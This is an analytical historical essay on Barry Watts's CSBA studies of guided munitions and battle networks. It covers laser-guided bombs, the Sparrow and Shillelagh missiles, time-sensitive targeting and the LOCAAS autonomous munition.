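# Barry Watts's studies of guided munitions and battle networks

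## Where the studies came from and what they asked

The American defence analyst Barry Watts wrote three reports on how weapons that steer themselves to a target, and the sensor networks that find the target, have changed war: *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011) and *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (2013). He wrote them at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a policy research institute in Washington. The reports build on the idea, discussed by Soviet officers and Pentagon planners since the 1970s, that accurate non-nuclear weapons would transform warfare as thoroughly as the tank and the aircraft carrier had between the world wars.

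Watts studied the subject closely for the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a US government study of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. From 1991 to 1993 he ran its task force on operations and effects under Eliot Cohen, the survey's director. He had flown F-4 fighter-bombers in Vietnam, taught logic and philosophy at the US Air Force Academy, and served two tours in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office where Andrew Marshall studied long-term military competition. After retiring from the Air Force in 1986, he worked for the aerospace company Northrop Grumman at its analysis centre, and he directed the centre from 1997 to 2001. He then headed the Pentagon office that reviews the services' spending plans, and joined CSBA in 2002.

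### The terms

A guided munition is a bomb, missile, shell or torpedo that corrects its course towards the target after launch. A laser-guided bomb, for instance, steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircrew holds on a bridge. Aimed fire is the older method, in which the weapon's course can't be corrected after launch. A tank gunner can't correct an ordinary round once it has left the 120-millimetre gun of an American M1.

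A battle network consists of the sensors, communications and command posts that find and track targets and pass their positions to weapons. Britain's air defences had one in 1940. A chain of radar stations tracked German bombers, and controllers used the tracks to send fighters to meet them.

Circular error probable (CEP), the usual measure of accuracy, is the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons should fall. Watts gives a CEP of 260 metres for an unguided 155-millimetre artillery shell fired at a target 30 kilometres away. A guidance kit that screws into the shell's nose, which the US Army was developing in 2013, reduces the CEP to 30 metres. The shell is lethal out to about 50 metres. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²), so about one unguided shell in forty and six guided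 shells in seven would land within 50 metres of it.

Watts preferred "guided" to the more fashionable "precision" because what counts as precise depends on the warhead. A 2,000-pound bomb that lands 20 feet off will still destroy most targets, but an anti-tank missile with a 20-pound warhead has missed at that distance. His definition also requires guidance in the last phase of flight, so it excludes most Cold War intercontinental missiles, no matter how accurate the instruments that aimed their warheads.

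### From "near zero miss" to a revolution in military affairs

On the American side, the line of thought that Watts inherited begins with a 1975 Pentagon planning study, the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program. Two defence agencies ran it, one responsible for advanced research and the other for nuclear weapons effects, and the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter drafted its summary report. Wohlstetter wanted a president to have options short of "massive nuclear destruction". Nuclear warheads appeal to militaries partly because they make up for bad aim. If a conventional weapon could arrive with "near zero miss", a small charge would be enough against many targets that had seemed to need a nuclear one. The report judged such weapons feasible and sketched a system that would connect them to advanced sensors.

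In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, set up a programme called Assault Breaker to try the idea out. The problem was Central Europe, where the Warsaw Pact had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as NATO. Assault Breaker aimed at the second wave, the armoured units still driving towards the front. An airborne radar called Pave Mover would pick out the moving columns. A missile with a range of 100 to 120 kilometres would fly to the area and release a load of small submunitions, and each of these would search the ground beneath it with an infrared sensor and attack any vehicle it detected. (One of the two types, Skeet, fired a metal slug at the vehicle from above. By his own strict definition, Watts notes, Skeet was precisely aimed and not guided.)

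By December 1982, tests at the White Sands range in New Mexico had persuaded Assault Breaker's backers that the concept worked. The tests were easier than combat would have been, because they used a ground-based version of the radar and stationary target vehicles. The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as a system, and a radar aircraft of the kind it called for did not formally enter service until 1997.

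Soviet officers still took the threat very seriously. Marshall recalled in a 2006 e-mail to Watts that the General Staff's classified journal had begun discussing it in the late 1970s, and that the Soviets had run exercises in which NATO had such weapons. They called the combination of long-range guided weapons, wide-area sensors and automated command the reconnaissance-strike complex. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, told the army newspaper *Red Star* that these complexes would raise the destructive power of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction.

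Ogarkov was forecasting, since neither superpower had a working complex in 1984 and neither completed one before the Cold War ended. Soviet writers of the period expected a single precision weapon to kill its target 60 to 90 per cent of the time, whether the target was fixed or mobile. That estimate has held up much better for fixed targets than for mobile ones. Watts records that in the 1991 war American aircrews had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when a launch had just revealed a launcher's position. The Soviets also had a particular reason for alarm, because they had spent a decade building up tanks and other traditional forces that the new weapons threatened to devalue. The CIA estimated that they were as much as ten years behind in the computers needed to match those weapons.

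In December 1990, with Soviet forces leaving Eastern Europe, Marshall told Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to put aside his work on the European balance and find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. The Gulf War broke out while Krepinevich was writing. Marshall's office began circulating his assessment in July 1992, and it set off the American debate of the 1990s. CSBA published it in 2002 as *The Military-Technical Revolution*. Krepinevich thought a revolution was under way but at an early stage, and he compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where massed British tanks broke through the German lines but then could not hold the ground.

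CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a study done under a Pentagon contract, reprints the definition of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) that Krepinevich published in 1994. By his definition, an RMA occurs when armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new operational concepts and adapted organisations, in a way that "fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict". Military effectiveness rises dramatically as a result, often tenfold or more.

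The definition sets no time limit. According to the 2010 study, a change counts as a revolution if it is large enough, however slowly it comes. That makes the claim of a revolution hard to refute, and Watts recognised the problem. He wrote in 2007 that a revolution "already six decades in the making" could just as readily be called evolution, and he left the verdict to his readers. The political scientist Stephen Biddle went further and argued that definitions of this kind fail to pick out a single revolutionary period in conventional warfare since 1918. The requirement of a tenfold improvement is easier to check. After the Gulf War, a Defense Science Board task force estimated that a ton of guided munitions destroyed as many targets as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones, which meets that requirement. It is less clear that the weapons meet the organisational half of the definition, since American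 forces had, according to the 2010 study, mostly used them to do familiar things more efficiently.

### The three reports

Watts began the first report in 2003 by asking how the maturing of non-nuclear guided munitions in the late 1980s and early 1990s had affected the way advanced militaries fight, especially the American services. The case studies raised a second, more interesting question about why some military communities had adopted guided weapons when they were still unreliable, while others resisted them for decades after they had been proven in combat.

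Watts had thought he had a solid grasp of the subject, but later called himself "profoundly mistaken". He finished a draft in 2004, left it alone for most of 2005, and then rewrote three of its five chapters from scratch. The largest change was that he decided munitions were too narrow a category and had to be treated together with the networks that find their targets. A munition that can hit any point on a map is of little use to a force that does not know which point to hit, and the Gulf War had shown how closely precision and targeting information were tied. When Watts (2006) briefed the Precision Strike Association that January, the title was still *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*. The report published in March 2007 added "and Battle Networks" after comments from an outside reader, Christopher Bowie of Northrop Grumman.

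Widening the subject moved its beginning. Watts had first meant to start in the 1980s, or at the earliest with the laser-guided bombs of 1968 to 1973. He ended with two dates from the Second World War, which he called "somewhat arbitrary, but defensible". The first is 1940, when the Royal Air Force used its radar network to concentrate fighters against German raids in the Battle of Britain. The second is 1943, the year of the first combat successes with guided weapons:

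- In March the German navy introduced a torpedo that homed on sound. Only three U-boats used it, and it reportedly sank several merchant ships.
- In May an American patrol aircraft sank the submarine U-640 with the Mark 24, another acoustic torpedo. The Allies eventually credited the Mark 24 with 37 submarines sunk and 18 damaged.
- In September fifteen German bombers, each carrying one radio-guided Fritz X glide bomb, attacked the Italian fleet as it sailed under the terms of Italy's surrender. Two of the bombs hit the battleship *Roma* and sank her.

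Guided weapons and battle networks had not yet been combined at either date. The British network of 1940 directed fighters armed with ordinary guns, and the guided weapons of 1943 relied on a bombardier's eyes or a listening device in the torpedo's nose. Watts did not claim that these early weapons changed the course of the war. But starting the history in the 1940s rather than in 1991 makes the change look much less like a revolution, and makes its slow and uneven adoption the main thing to explain.

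In the 2011 report, published on 3 June, Watts returned to the 1992 assessment and asked what had become of it. Marshall and others had imagined two sides duelling at long range with reconnaissance-strike complexes. But nearly twenty years later, according to CSBA's press summary of Watts's finding (2011), the United States was still the only country able to conduct precision strike worldwide. Looking ahead to 2040–2050, Watts named five ways war might change once opponents caught up.

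In the 2013 report, published on 7 August, Watts shortened the period he considered to "the next decade or two". He asked how the spread of guided munitions, sensors and targeting networks would alter war and America's ability to send forces overseas, and why the spread had been so slow.

### The unsigned study of 2010

The contract study that reprints Krepinevich's definition is dated December 2010, six months before Watts's second report. The Pentagon released it with long passages missing and the author's name blacked out. It argues at length for five forecasts about war up to 2050, but crediting that reasoning to Watts requires evidence that he wrote the study.

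Watts probably wrote the 2010 contract study, and the 2011 report almost certainly grew out of it. The naval analyst Andrew Erickson reposted CSBA's announcement of the 2011 report under the heading *Barry Watts, CSBA* (2011), and all five forecasts in it match the 2010 list word for word. Much of the opening matches too. CSBA's abstract of Watts's report has the same sentence on Soviet theorists, the same Ogarkov quotation and lead-in, and the same description of the reconnaissance-strike complex. A colleague could still have drafted parts of the study, since institutes reuse their own prose. The five forecasts can safely be credited to Watts because CSBA published them under his name, but the supporting arguments found only in the 2010 version are better credited to CSBA.

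The blacked-out passages also suggest who the client was, which the released copy does not identify. The first ones on the opening page fall where the 2011 abstract discusses the Office of Net Assessment and Krepinevich's paper. The contract number begins with the same characters as the one on *Speculative Analysis of RMA Velocity* (2010), an Office of Net Assessment report from the same autumn, though those characters identify only a purchasing office and a year. Marshall's Office of Net Assessment is the most likely client, but this is not proven.

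### Who shaped the work

Watts thanks Marshall first in the acknowledgements of the 2007 study, for insisting from the outset that it include cases from every service. That advice led to the study's main finding about who adopts guided weapons and why. Krepinevich, by then the head of CSBA, commented on the whole draft. Robert Work, the colleague who helped Watts most with his conclusions, drew on several years of war games that the Office of Net Assessment had sponsored. CSBA took money from foundations, corporations, government and individuals, and Watts had spent about fifteen years with a company that sells surveillance drones and stealth bombers to the Pentagon.

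The people who had proposed the revolution in 1992 also advised on the study of how far it had progressed. This does not make the findings wrong, and Watts did not simply promote the idea. He reported that the long-range duel Marshall had envisioned had not materialised, and he blamed the culture of his own former service for its slowness to adopt laser-guided bombs. The advisers' influence shows more in the choice of questions. The cases are mostly American, the dangers considered are those to American forces, and the later reports spend more effort on when other countries will catch up than on whether a war between equals would follow the pattern assumed in the war games.

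## Laser-guided bombs and the slow adoption of guided weapons

The laser-guided bomb worked almost from its first day in combat in 1968, but the US Air Force did not build its strike operations around it until after the 1991 Gulf War. To explain the delay in his 2007 report, Watts compared bomber crews with submariners, who had adopted guided weapons early, and with tank crews, who were still firing unguided rounds at the time.

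A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with movable fins and a sensor on its nose. In the earliest version, one F-4 circled the target and held a laser beam on it, while a second F-4 dived and released the bomb into the cone of laser light reflecting off the target. The cone was about 6,000 feet across at 12,000 feet above the ground, narrowing towards the ground. A bomb inside the cone could detect the laser spot and steer towards it. The bomb fell for about 30 seconds, during which the circling crew had to fly a predictable path within sight of the target. Cloud, smoke or haze could hide the spot.

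### The record in Vietnam

In the first combat trial, from May to August 1968, crews dropped 76 laser-guided bombs, and more than half scored direct hits. In April 1972 the Air Force received six Pave Knife pods, which carried a swivelling laser under the aircraft and let the crew keep the beam on the target while manoeuvring. The pods made laser bombing possible around Hanoi, where gunners and missile crews would probably have shot down an aircraft flying slow circles.

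Between February 1972 and February 1973 American aircraft dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, and Air Force analysts assessed 48 per cent as direct hits. Watts gives an estimated circular error probable (CEP) of 10 to 15 feet for these bombs. F-105s dive-bombing heavily defended targets in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 had a CEP of about 500 feet.

Suppose a bomb must land within 25 feet of a target to destroy it. The bell-curve formula used earlier for artillery shells gives each bomb a chance p = 1 − 2^(−(25/CEP)²) of landing that close.

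- With a CEP of 500 feet, p = 1 − 2^(−0.0025), or about 0.0017. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, the number of bombs n must satisfy (1 − p)^n = 0.1, which gives about 1,330 bombs.
- With a CEP of 12.5 feet, p = 1 − 2^(−4), so a single bomb has about a 94 per cent chance.

Besides the direct hits, some 4,000 bombs had a CEP of 25 feet, meaning that about half of them landed within that distance. Together with the direct hits, that makes about two-thirds of all the bombs, well short of the 94 per cent that a bell curve predicts. The curve makes no allowance for bombs that fail to pick up the laser spot, as about 15 per cent did in 1969. At the real rate, two bombs, still far fewer than 1,330, give about an 89 per cent chance of a hit within 25 feet.

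The two CEPs also come from different conditions. The F-105 crews were diving through some of the heaviest air defences in the world, while the laser-guided figure covers all of Southeast Asia. Watts's estimate of a 33- to 50-fold difference therefore probably overstates how much more accurate the new weapon was.

The Thanh Hoa bridge, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, allows a fairer comparison because crews attacked the same target with both kinds of bomb. From 1965 to 1968 the Air Force and Navy flew about 870 sorties against it and lost eleven aircraft without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972 fourteen F-4s attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 small unguided ones, and knocked the western span off its abutment. No train crossed for the rest of the year, but the North Vietnamese soon had trucks moving again until further raids stopped them. A month after the bridge attack, laser-guided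 bombs destroyed the three generators of the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant without breaching the dam they stood on. Crews with unguided bombs could hardly have attacked the plant under the rules protecting civilians.

### Why the Air Force waited

In 1973 analysts at the RAND Corporation called the laser-guided bomb's results "spectacularly good" and urged the Air Force to press ahead. The Air Force improved the bomb over the next two decades but did not plan its wars around it.

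General John Vogt, who commanded the air campaign of 1972 and later led the US Air Forces in Europe, stressed the limits of laser-guided bombs in a 1975 interview. He recalled that the weather had allowed their use for only one eight-hour period during the eleven days of bombing in December 1972. He expected Europe to be worse, with darkness or very bad weather for nine months of the year. Planners also believed that Warsaw Pact missiles would force NATO aircraft to fly within a few hundred feet of the ground, too low for the early bombs. The Air Force developed a version for low-level release, but it was costly and troublesome. In 1985 the Secretary of the Air Force halted the programme with less than a tenth of the planned kits in stock, though production later resumed.

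By then the Air Force seemed to have a cheaper alternative in the F-16, whose computer continuously showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land. The F-16 was so accurate on practice ranges that many officers thought guided bombs unnecessary, an idea known as "smart jet, dumb bomb." But it was less accurate from greater heights, because an aiming error is an angle and the miss grows with distance. Watts calculates that in a 45-degree dive, an error of five thousandths of a radian makes a bomb miss by about 25 feet when released from 3,500 feet, and by 127 feet when released from 18,000 feet. Crews over Iraq in 1991 often released from about 18,000 feet to stay above guns and shoulder-fired missiles, and even a 2,000-pound bomb leaves most small targets standing if it misses by 127 feet.

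Watts attributes much of the delay to the culture of fighter squadrons. Weather and the F-16 were reasonable grounds for caution, but he thinks they do not fully explain the delay. Until the late 1970s, a pilot's standing among his peers depended on how well he could dive-bomb by hand, a skill that laser-guided bombs threatened to devalue. Pilots also identified with their aircraft more than with the munitions, and their leaders preferred to spend money on new aircraft.

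The best evidence for this view is what the Air Force did not do. If weather had been the real obstacle, a service that wanted guided bombs would have looked for another way to guide them. In the late 1980s the Air Force and Navy tested cheap inertial kits, which need no view of the target, but then ignored them until after the Gulf War. Regular practice with live bombs would also have revealed that Europe's humid air weakened a laser beam more than the air over Vietnam had, but no one found this out until the late 1980s. This evidence shows a lack of interest, but the link between that and pilots' status is Watts's inference. Watts, who had flown F-4s, offers it as a suspicion and concedes that a fully satisfying explanation is hard to find.

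In 1991 the Air Force as an institution still expected unguided bombs to do most of the damage. A small planning group in Riyadh and Washington, including Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula and Colonel John Warden, instead built the campaign around guided bombs. They had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and guide laser bombs onto them, where Vogt had had six pods, and the desert offered few places to hide. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, F-117 stealth aircraft hit their aim points with nearly 80 per cent of 2,065 bombs, though Congress's auditors later argued that the true rate might be as low as 55 per cent. Even the lower rate was enough to change how the Air Force planned. Its staffs had always worked out how many aircraft to send against each target, but they now began to ask how many targets each aircraft could attack.

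The Navy was even slower to adopt guided bombs. Its carriers had little room for them in 1991, and its crews dropped 632 laser-guided bombs, compared with the Air Force's 8,345. A decade later, in the first months of the war in Afghanistan, about half of the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air-defence targets missed. The crews had trained little with these bombs, and their laser pod was unreliable.

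David Mets of the US Air Force's Air University, another historian of these weapons, asked in *The Long Search for a Surgical Strike* how far the weapons' own shortcomings had kept airmen from realising their hopes. Those shortcomings are a plausible explanation for the years before 1968, but a much weaker one for the years after 1972, because laser-guided bombs had already brought down the bridge.

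### Submariners, fighter crews and tank crews

American submariners accepted guided torpedoes before the Second World War had ended, although the early ones were poor weapons. According to Watts's 2006 briefing, the air-dropped Mark 24 had a speed of only 12 knots. Its post-war successor, the Mark 37, which submarines fired at other submarines, was slower than the first Soviet nuclear submarines, and the Navy had no torpedo fast enough to catch them until the Mark 48 arrived in the early 1970s. Submariners put up with these weapons because a torpedo running straight at a fixed depth has little chance of hitting a submerged submarine, which can turn, climb and dive. The only torpedo without homing that the Navy introduced after 1945 carried a nuclear warhead.

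Fighter crews had a worse experience with the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile meant to destroy Soviet bombers at night, in cloud and from beyond visual range. Over North Vietnam it mostly failed. Its hand-soldered vacuum-tube electronics broke down under the strain of service, and about two-thirds of the missiles fired between 1971 and 1973 malfunctioned. Pilots rarely fired at targets they couldn't see because they were afraid of shooting down their own side, and only two of the missile's 56 kills came from beyond visual range. Crews also took more than a third of their shots between 1965 and 1968 from positions where the missile could not have worked. They often fired two or more at one aircraft because they knew how unreliable the missile was, which further lowered the kill rate per missile.

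| Period and count | Firings | Kills | Kill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | 331 | 26 | 7.9% |
| Vietnam, 1971–73 | 281 | 30 | 10.7% |
| Vietnam, total | 612 | 56 | 9.2% |
| Gulf War, 1991, all reported firings | 88 | 26 | 29.5% |
| Gulf War, 1991, only engagements that ended in a kill | 42 | 26 | 61.9% |

Navy crews had largely given up on the Sparrow by 1972, when they scored 23 of their 24 kills with the simpler heat-seeking Sidewinder. The services kept paying for the Sparrow because no gun or short-range missile could stop a bomber at night before it came within reach of a carrier or a city. Solid-state electronics made the Sparrow reliable from 1976, and in 1991 it accounted for 26 of the coalition's 38 air-to-air kills.

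How much the missile had improved depends on the count. Watts prefers the 62 per cent rate and speaks of a sixfold improvement, but that rate leaves out engagements in which the missile achieved nothing, which the Vietnam figures include. The comparable rate is 29.5 per cent, a threefold improvement. That figure may be too low, because it comes from supply records that could include missiles lost to sand or rough handling. The air command's daily reports, which should have recorded every shot by the F-15Cs that scored 24 of the 26 kills, list only 43 missiles. If those reports are complete, the true rate was above 50 per cent. Some of the improvement also came from the pilots' much better training, the radar aircraft that directed them and their equipment for telling friend from foe.

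The US Army tried to replace the tank gun with a missile and gave up. In the 1950s and 1960s it feared that Soviet armour would soon defeat any shell a tank could fire, so it developed the Shillelagh, a missile fired through the gun barrel and steered by an infrared link. The Army bought more than 88,000. In 338 test firings in 1970 and 1971, the missile hit 80 per cent of the time at ranges under 2,000 metres and 70 per cent of the time between 2,000 and 3,000 metres, a far better record than the Sparrow's in Vietnam. In the field, though, the electronics suffered from shock and dirt, the tracker often failed, and crews believed that firing ordinary shells knocked the missile system out of alignment. The Army decided in 1978 and 1980 to withdraw most of the vehicles that carried it.

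It could do so because the gun had improved. A dart of depleted uranium leaves the M1's gun at over 1,600 metres a second and takes about two seconds to cover 3,000 metres, too little time for a tank to get out of the way. In 1991 American crews destroyed Soviet-built T-72s at that range and beyond.

### Elusive targets

Watts concluded from these cases that a military community adopts guided weapons early when its targets are elusive and it has no unguided weapon that will do the job, though its institutional culture can hold it back even then. He initially measured elusiveness by the number of dimensions in which the target can move, an idea he credits to Robert Work. Submarines and aircraft move in three dimensions, tanks in two, and bridges don't move at all. The shooter's movement matters less, because a pilot or gunner can hold steady at the moment of firing.

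In this form the idea makes a definite prediction, and the cases roughly support it. Submariners and fighter crews adopted guided weapons early, while the Air Force's bombing community adopted them late. The idea is harder to apply to fixed targets. A concrete aircraft shelter doesn't move, yet destroying the aircraft inside takes a hit within three or four metres of the aim point. Watts solved this by calling the shelter elusive in a "broader" sense. By the end of the report, he was also using the word for very distant targets and for missile launchers that hide soon after firing.

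That stretches the word "elusive" too far. If a target is elusive whenever unguided weapons can't reliably destroy it, the claim that elusive targets lead forces to adopt guided weapons is nearly the same as the claim that forces adopt guided weapons when they need them. The wider meaning also makes the prediction wrong. The Thanh Hoa bridge had survived 870 sorties, so it was as elusive in this sense as any target of the war, and the Air Force should have been among the first to change. It wasn't, and we would still need culture to explain why.

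The evidence better supports the second part of the explanation, the available alternatives. The army that took missiles off its tanks gave them to its infantry and helicopters. All of them were shooting at enemy tanks, so the target's freedom to move cannot explain the difference. Tanks, unlike foot soldiers, had a 120-millimetre gun to use instead. Similarly, after Soviet-made missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, Israel had its own anti-ship missile in service by the 1973 war, while the US Navy did not have one until 1977. Both navies faced small missile boats, but only the Americans had carrier aircraft that could destroy the boats before they came within range.

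Much of the laser-guided bomb's history fits the same pattern. The Air Force adopted it quickly over Vietnam, where no other weapon could bring down the bridges, and lost interest when it turned back to cloudy Europe and acquired the F-16. Culture is needed only to explain why the service believed for so long that the F-16 was an alternative to guided bombs, and why it did so little about the weather. That is a real role, but a smaller one than Watts gives it. He and Work also developed the cultural explanation from the same cases it is meant to explain, so it has not been tested independently. One possible test was already visible in 2007, when the services were hesitating over weapons that choose their own targets.

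### Revolution or evolution

About 8 per cent of the munitions American forces used in the 1991 air campaign were guided, compared with about 65 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over the four large campaigns from 1991 to 2003 (Iraq, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq again), just over half of the guided weapons were laser-guided bombs. Most of the others in the last two campaigns were Joint Direct Attack Munitions (JDAMs), ordinary bombs with a tail kit that steers to a set of coordinates by satellite and inertial navigation. Vogt's objection did not apply to JDAMs, because they work through cloud. They were first used in the campaign over Serbia in 1999, when B-2 bombers dropped 652 of the 2,000-pound version with a CEP of about 4 metres. Long-range cruise missiles made up only about 3 per cent of the guided weapons in the four campaigns.

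Watts warns against treating these figures, which record what American forces used, as a measure of what the weapons achieved. To show what they achieved, he points to the declining need for massed bombing. On 3 February 1945, more than 930 American B-17s bombed one district of Berlin because only a huge number of bombs could make up for their inaccuracy. In a test in September 2003, a single B-2 released 80 JDAMs in under 30 seconds, each aimed at a different point.

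To show that guided weapons revolutionised war, one needs a case in which they made a new way of fighting possible, since doing the same damage with fewer bombers could just be the old kind of war fought more efficiently. Watts offers Afghanistan in late 2001. About a dozen teams of American special forces, working with CIA officers and Afghan opposition fighters and supported by guided bombs, brought down the Taliban government within weeks. In January 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, presented the campaign as proof that war had changed.

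Stephen Biddle, already sceptical of the usual definitions of a revolution, disagreed with Rumsfeld in a long study and an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He saw more continuity with earlier wars than novelty, and doubted that the method would work widely elsewhere. He wrote that precision air power had been "necessary" to turn a stalemated civil war into a Taliban collapse, but "far from sufficient".

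Watts built on the concession, replying that if the result could not have happened without guided munitions and battle networks, then they had made something new possible, even though other causes contributed. He was "unquestionably inclined" to see a sharp break, but he accepted that his evidence could not prove one.

Watts and Biddle disagree less than they seem to. Watts is right that the bombs made a large difference, since the Afghan opposition had been stuck in a stalemate before the Americans arrived. But the campaign depended on a local army that was already in the field, so Biddle can still doubt that the method would work elsewhere. The invasion of Iraq is even weaker evidence against that doubt, because the contest was, in Watts's own words, "grossly uneven". Watts still treats it as strong support for the view that an old-style army stands little chance against the new methods,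 and Work described Iraq's heavy forces as little more than an array of targets waiting for attack. The United States did not face an enemy with comparable guided weapons and networks in any of the four campaigns.

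## Targeting networks and a munition meant to find its own targets

By 2007 American aircraft could hit almost any fixed point whose coordinates their crews knew. In a CSBA report that year, Watts treated accuracy as a solved problem for all but the most elusive surface targets. He argued that a munition's effectiveness now depended more on the targeting information from its battle network than on the munition itself.

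Jasper Welch, a retired Air Force major general, had made the same argument in an unpublished paper in 1996. He expected better information to make each ton of guided munitions at least ten times as lethal. Planners would match warheads to targets more closely, strike when a target was most vulnerable or valuable, and pick out the targets whose loss would cripple a larger system. A mobile missile launcher, for example, is a much more valuable target before it has fired than afterwards. Watts agreed that there was much to gain but pointed out that opponents would work just as hard to deny the Americans this information.

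### From detection to strike

On 7 April 2003 American intelligence reported that leaders of Iraq's ruling Ba'ath Party were in the al-Mansour district of Baghdad. The air operations centre's cell for urgent targets sent the coordinates to a B-1 bomber already in the air, and the crew dropped satellite-guided JDAM bombs. According to Watts, the bombs hit 12 minutes after the decision to attack.

The 12 minutes do not include the time officers spent obtaining the report and deciding to trust it. The strike killed civilians but not Saddam Hussein, whom the Americans hoped to kill. More accurate bombs would not have changed that result, because the information about who was there was wrong or out of date.

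The Air Force calls this method time-sensitive targeting. It grew out of the 1999 air campaign over Serbia, when B-2 bombers flew about 14 hours from Missouri and controllers could give them new targets until an hour before they arrived. In Afghanistan in 2001, the secretary of defense had to approve most strikes on newly found targets, which sometimes caused significant delays. Commanders had greatly reduced these delays by 2003.

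In the 1991 Gulf War, 20 per cent of sorties received or changed their targets after take-off, compared with more than 90 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 figure comes from early data in an Air Force planning document. It covers sorties that received updated target information, which could mean a new target or just a better position for the old one, so the two counts may not be exactly comparable and the real change may be smaller.

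### Sharing radar tracks at sea

The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) joins the radars of several ships and aircraft. A missile skimming the waves may be below one ship's horizon but visible to another's radar. CEC shares the radar measurements themselves, whereas older data links share the tracks that each ship's computer has worked out from its own radar. Every ship combines the same measurements using the same processor, so all of them arrive at the same track. The track is precise enough for a ship to fire at a target that its own radar can't see.

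CEC had to work with Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, which kept its own tracks. In the late 1990s the two did not work together reliably, and one aircraft could appear on a ship's displays as two. The Navy put off CEC's main operational test from 1998 to 2001 while engineers worked on the software. Watts expected the services to bring such problems under control eventually, as they moved to open software that different manufacturers' systems could share.

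Progress has been slow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from a Washington policy institute, describes the US Army, Navy and Air Force separately trying to build much the same network. Ukraine has done better with Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps manage about 400 types of drone. Its developers connected modern sensors first and older military systems later, whereas the Americans have mostly worked on getting old systems to communicate. Watts was probably right that the problem could be solved, but he underestimated how long the American services would keep building separate networks.

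Moving targets are especially difficult for any network to handle. A vehicle travelling at 25 miles an hour can move about 1,100 feet during a bomb's 30-second fall. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that radar could steer a modified JDAM onto a moving vehicle. But the bomb generally needed several position updates a second over a data link, which an enemy could jam. A munition that could recognise the target on its own would not need those updates.

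### The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small munition designed to find its own targets. An aircraft would release it up to 100 kilometres from the search area. According to a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) fact sheet, a small turbojet could keep it flying for up to 30 minutes. As it flew, it scanned the ground with a laser radar, which captures an object's shape by measuring the distance to each point the beam touches. Automatic target recognition software compared the shape with an onboard catalogue of military vehicles. If it found a match, the munition chose an aim point and set its warhead to form a long rod, a slug or a spray of fragments, depending on how hard the target was.

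The best argument for LOCAAS was the failed hunt for Iraq's mobile missile launchers in 1991. The launchers left their hiding places only long enough to fire from surveyed sites. Coalition aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 of them, probably four times as many as Iraq owned, but researchers on the Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm a single kill by fixed-wing aircraft. Watts thought a swarm of LOCAAS munitions spread over a wide area could do much to solve the problem.

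He gives a planned search area of 50 square kilometres for each munition, while the FAS figure is 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres. In a flight test reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, LOCAAS covered more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, or about 300 kilometres an hour. A rough calculation of what a hunt would involve can use this speed and the smaller search area, and assume that a launcher fires and drives away at 50 kilometres an hour and that the munitions start 100 kilometres from it.

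- The munitions take about 20 minutes to arrive, and by then the launcher could be up to 16.7 kilometres away.
- The area to search is π × 16.7², or about 870 square kilometres, which takes 18 munitions.
- At $75,000 each, the 18 munitions cost $1.35 million.

Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but 20 minutes might be long enough for the launcher to hide. LOCAAS would have worked best if aircraft had released it near likely firing sites before the launchers came out.

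The $75,000 price was well above DARPA's target of $33,000 in 1998 dollars, and inflation explains only a small part of the rise. Lockheed Martin's programme manager gave the higher figure in late 2005, assuming an order of 50,000, which would have cost $3.75 billion. Watts thought LOCAAS would be a bargain even at $100,000 because cruise missiles cost far more. But a cruise missile can hit a known target from much farther away, so the two weapons were not close substitutes.

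Watts judged that target recognition had been surprisingly successful, though engineers had expected it to be the hardest part. Much of the evidence came from the manufacturer. The journalist Graham Warwick described the last of three flights by an early unpowered version, in which the munition picked out a Scud launcher from a group of tanks 1.8 kilometres away. Lockheed said the munition would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. After the later operator-controlled test, the company counted five successful flights, one with a live warhead.

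*Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006), a paper on the Air Force laboratory's own demonstration, is the nearest thing to an independent account. It reports that an operator could redirect the munition over a commercial satellite link, but this does not show how often the software would mistake a lorry for a launcher. Five successes don't show that either, because a weapon that failed 45 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

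Small error rates also matter more as the search area grows. If the software made one false identification in every 500 square kilometres, a search of 870 square kilometres would produce one or two, on average, for a single real launcher. But the pilots of 1991 had done very badly at the same task.

### How LOCAAS differed from the Sidewinder

Watts argued that robotic weapons already existed. The Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, steers itself to an enemy aircraft after launch without human control. But the pilot must first get the target in the seeker's view and between the missile's minimum and maximum ranges. In Watts's account, LOCAAS greatly relaxed these limits.

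He was right about the engineering, but his comparison leaves out a difference in who chooses the target. A pilot who fires a Sidewinder chooses the particular aircraft to attack. An officer who sent LOCAAS to search 50 square kilometres would choose an area and a type of vehicle, and software would pick which vehicle to destroy.

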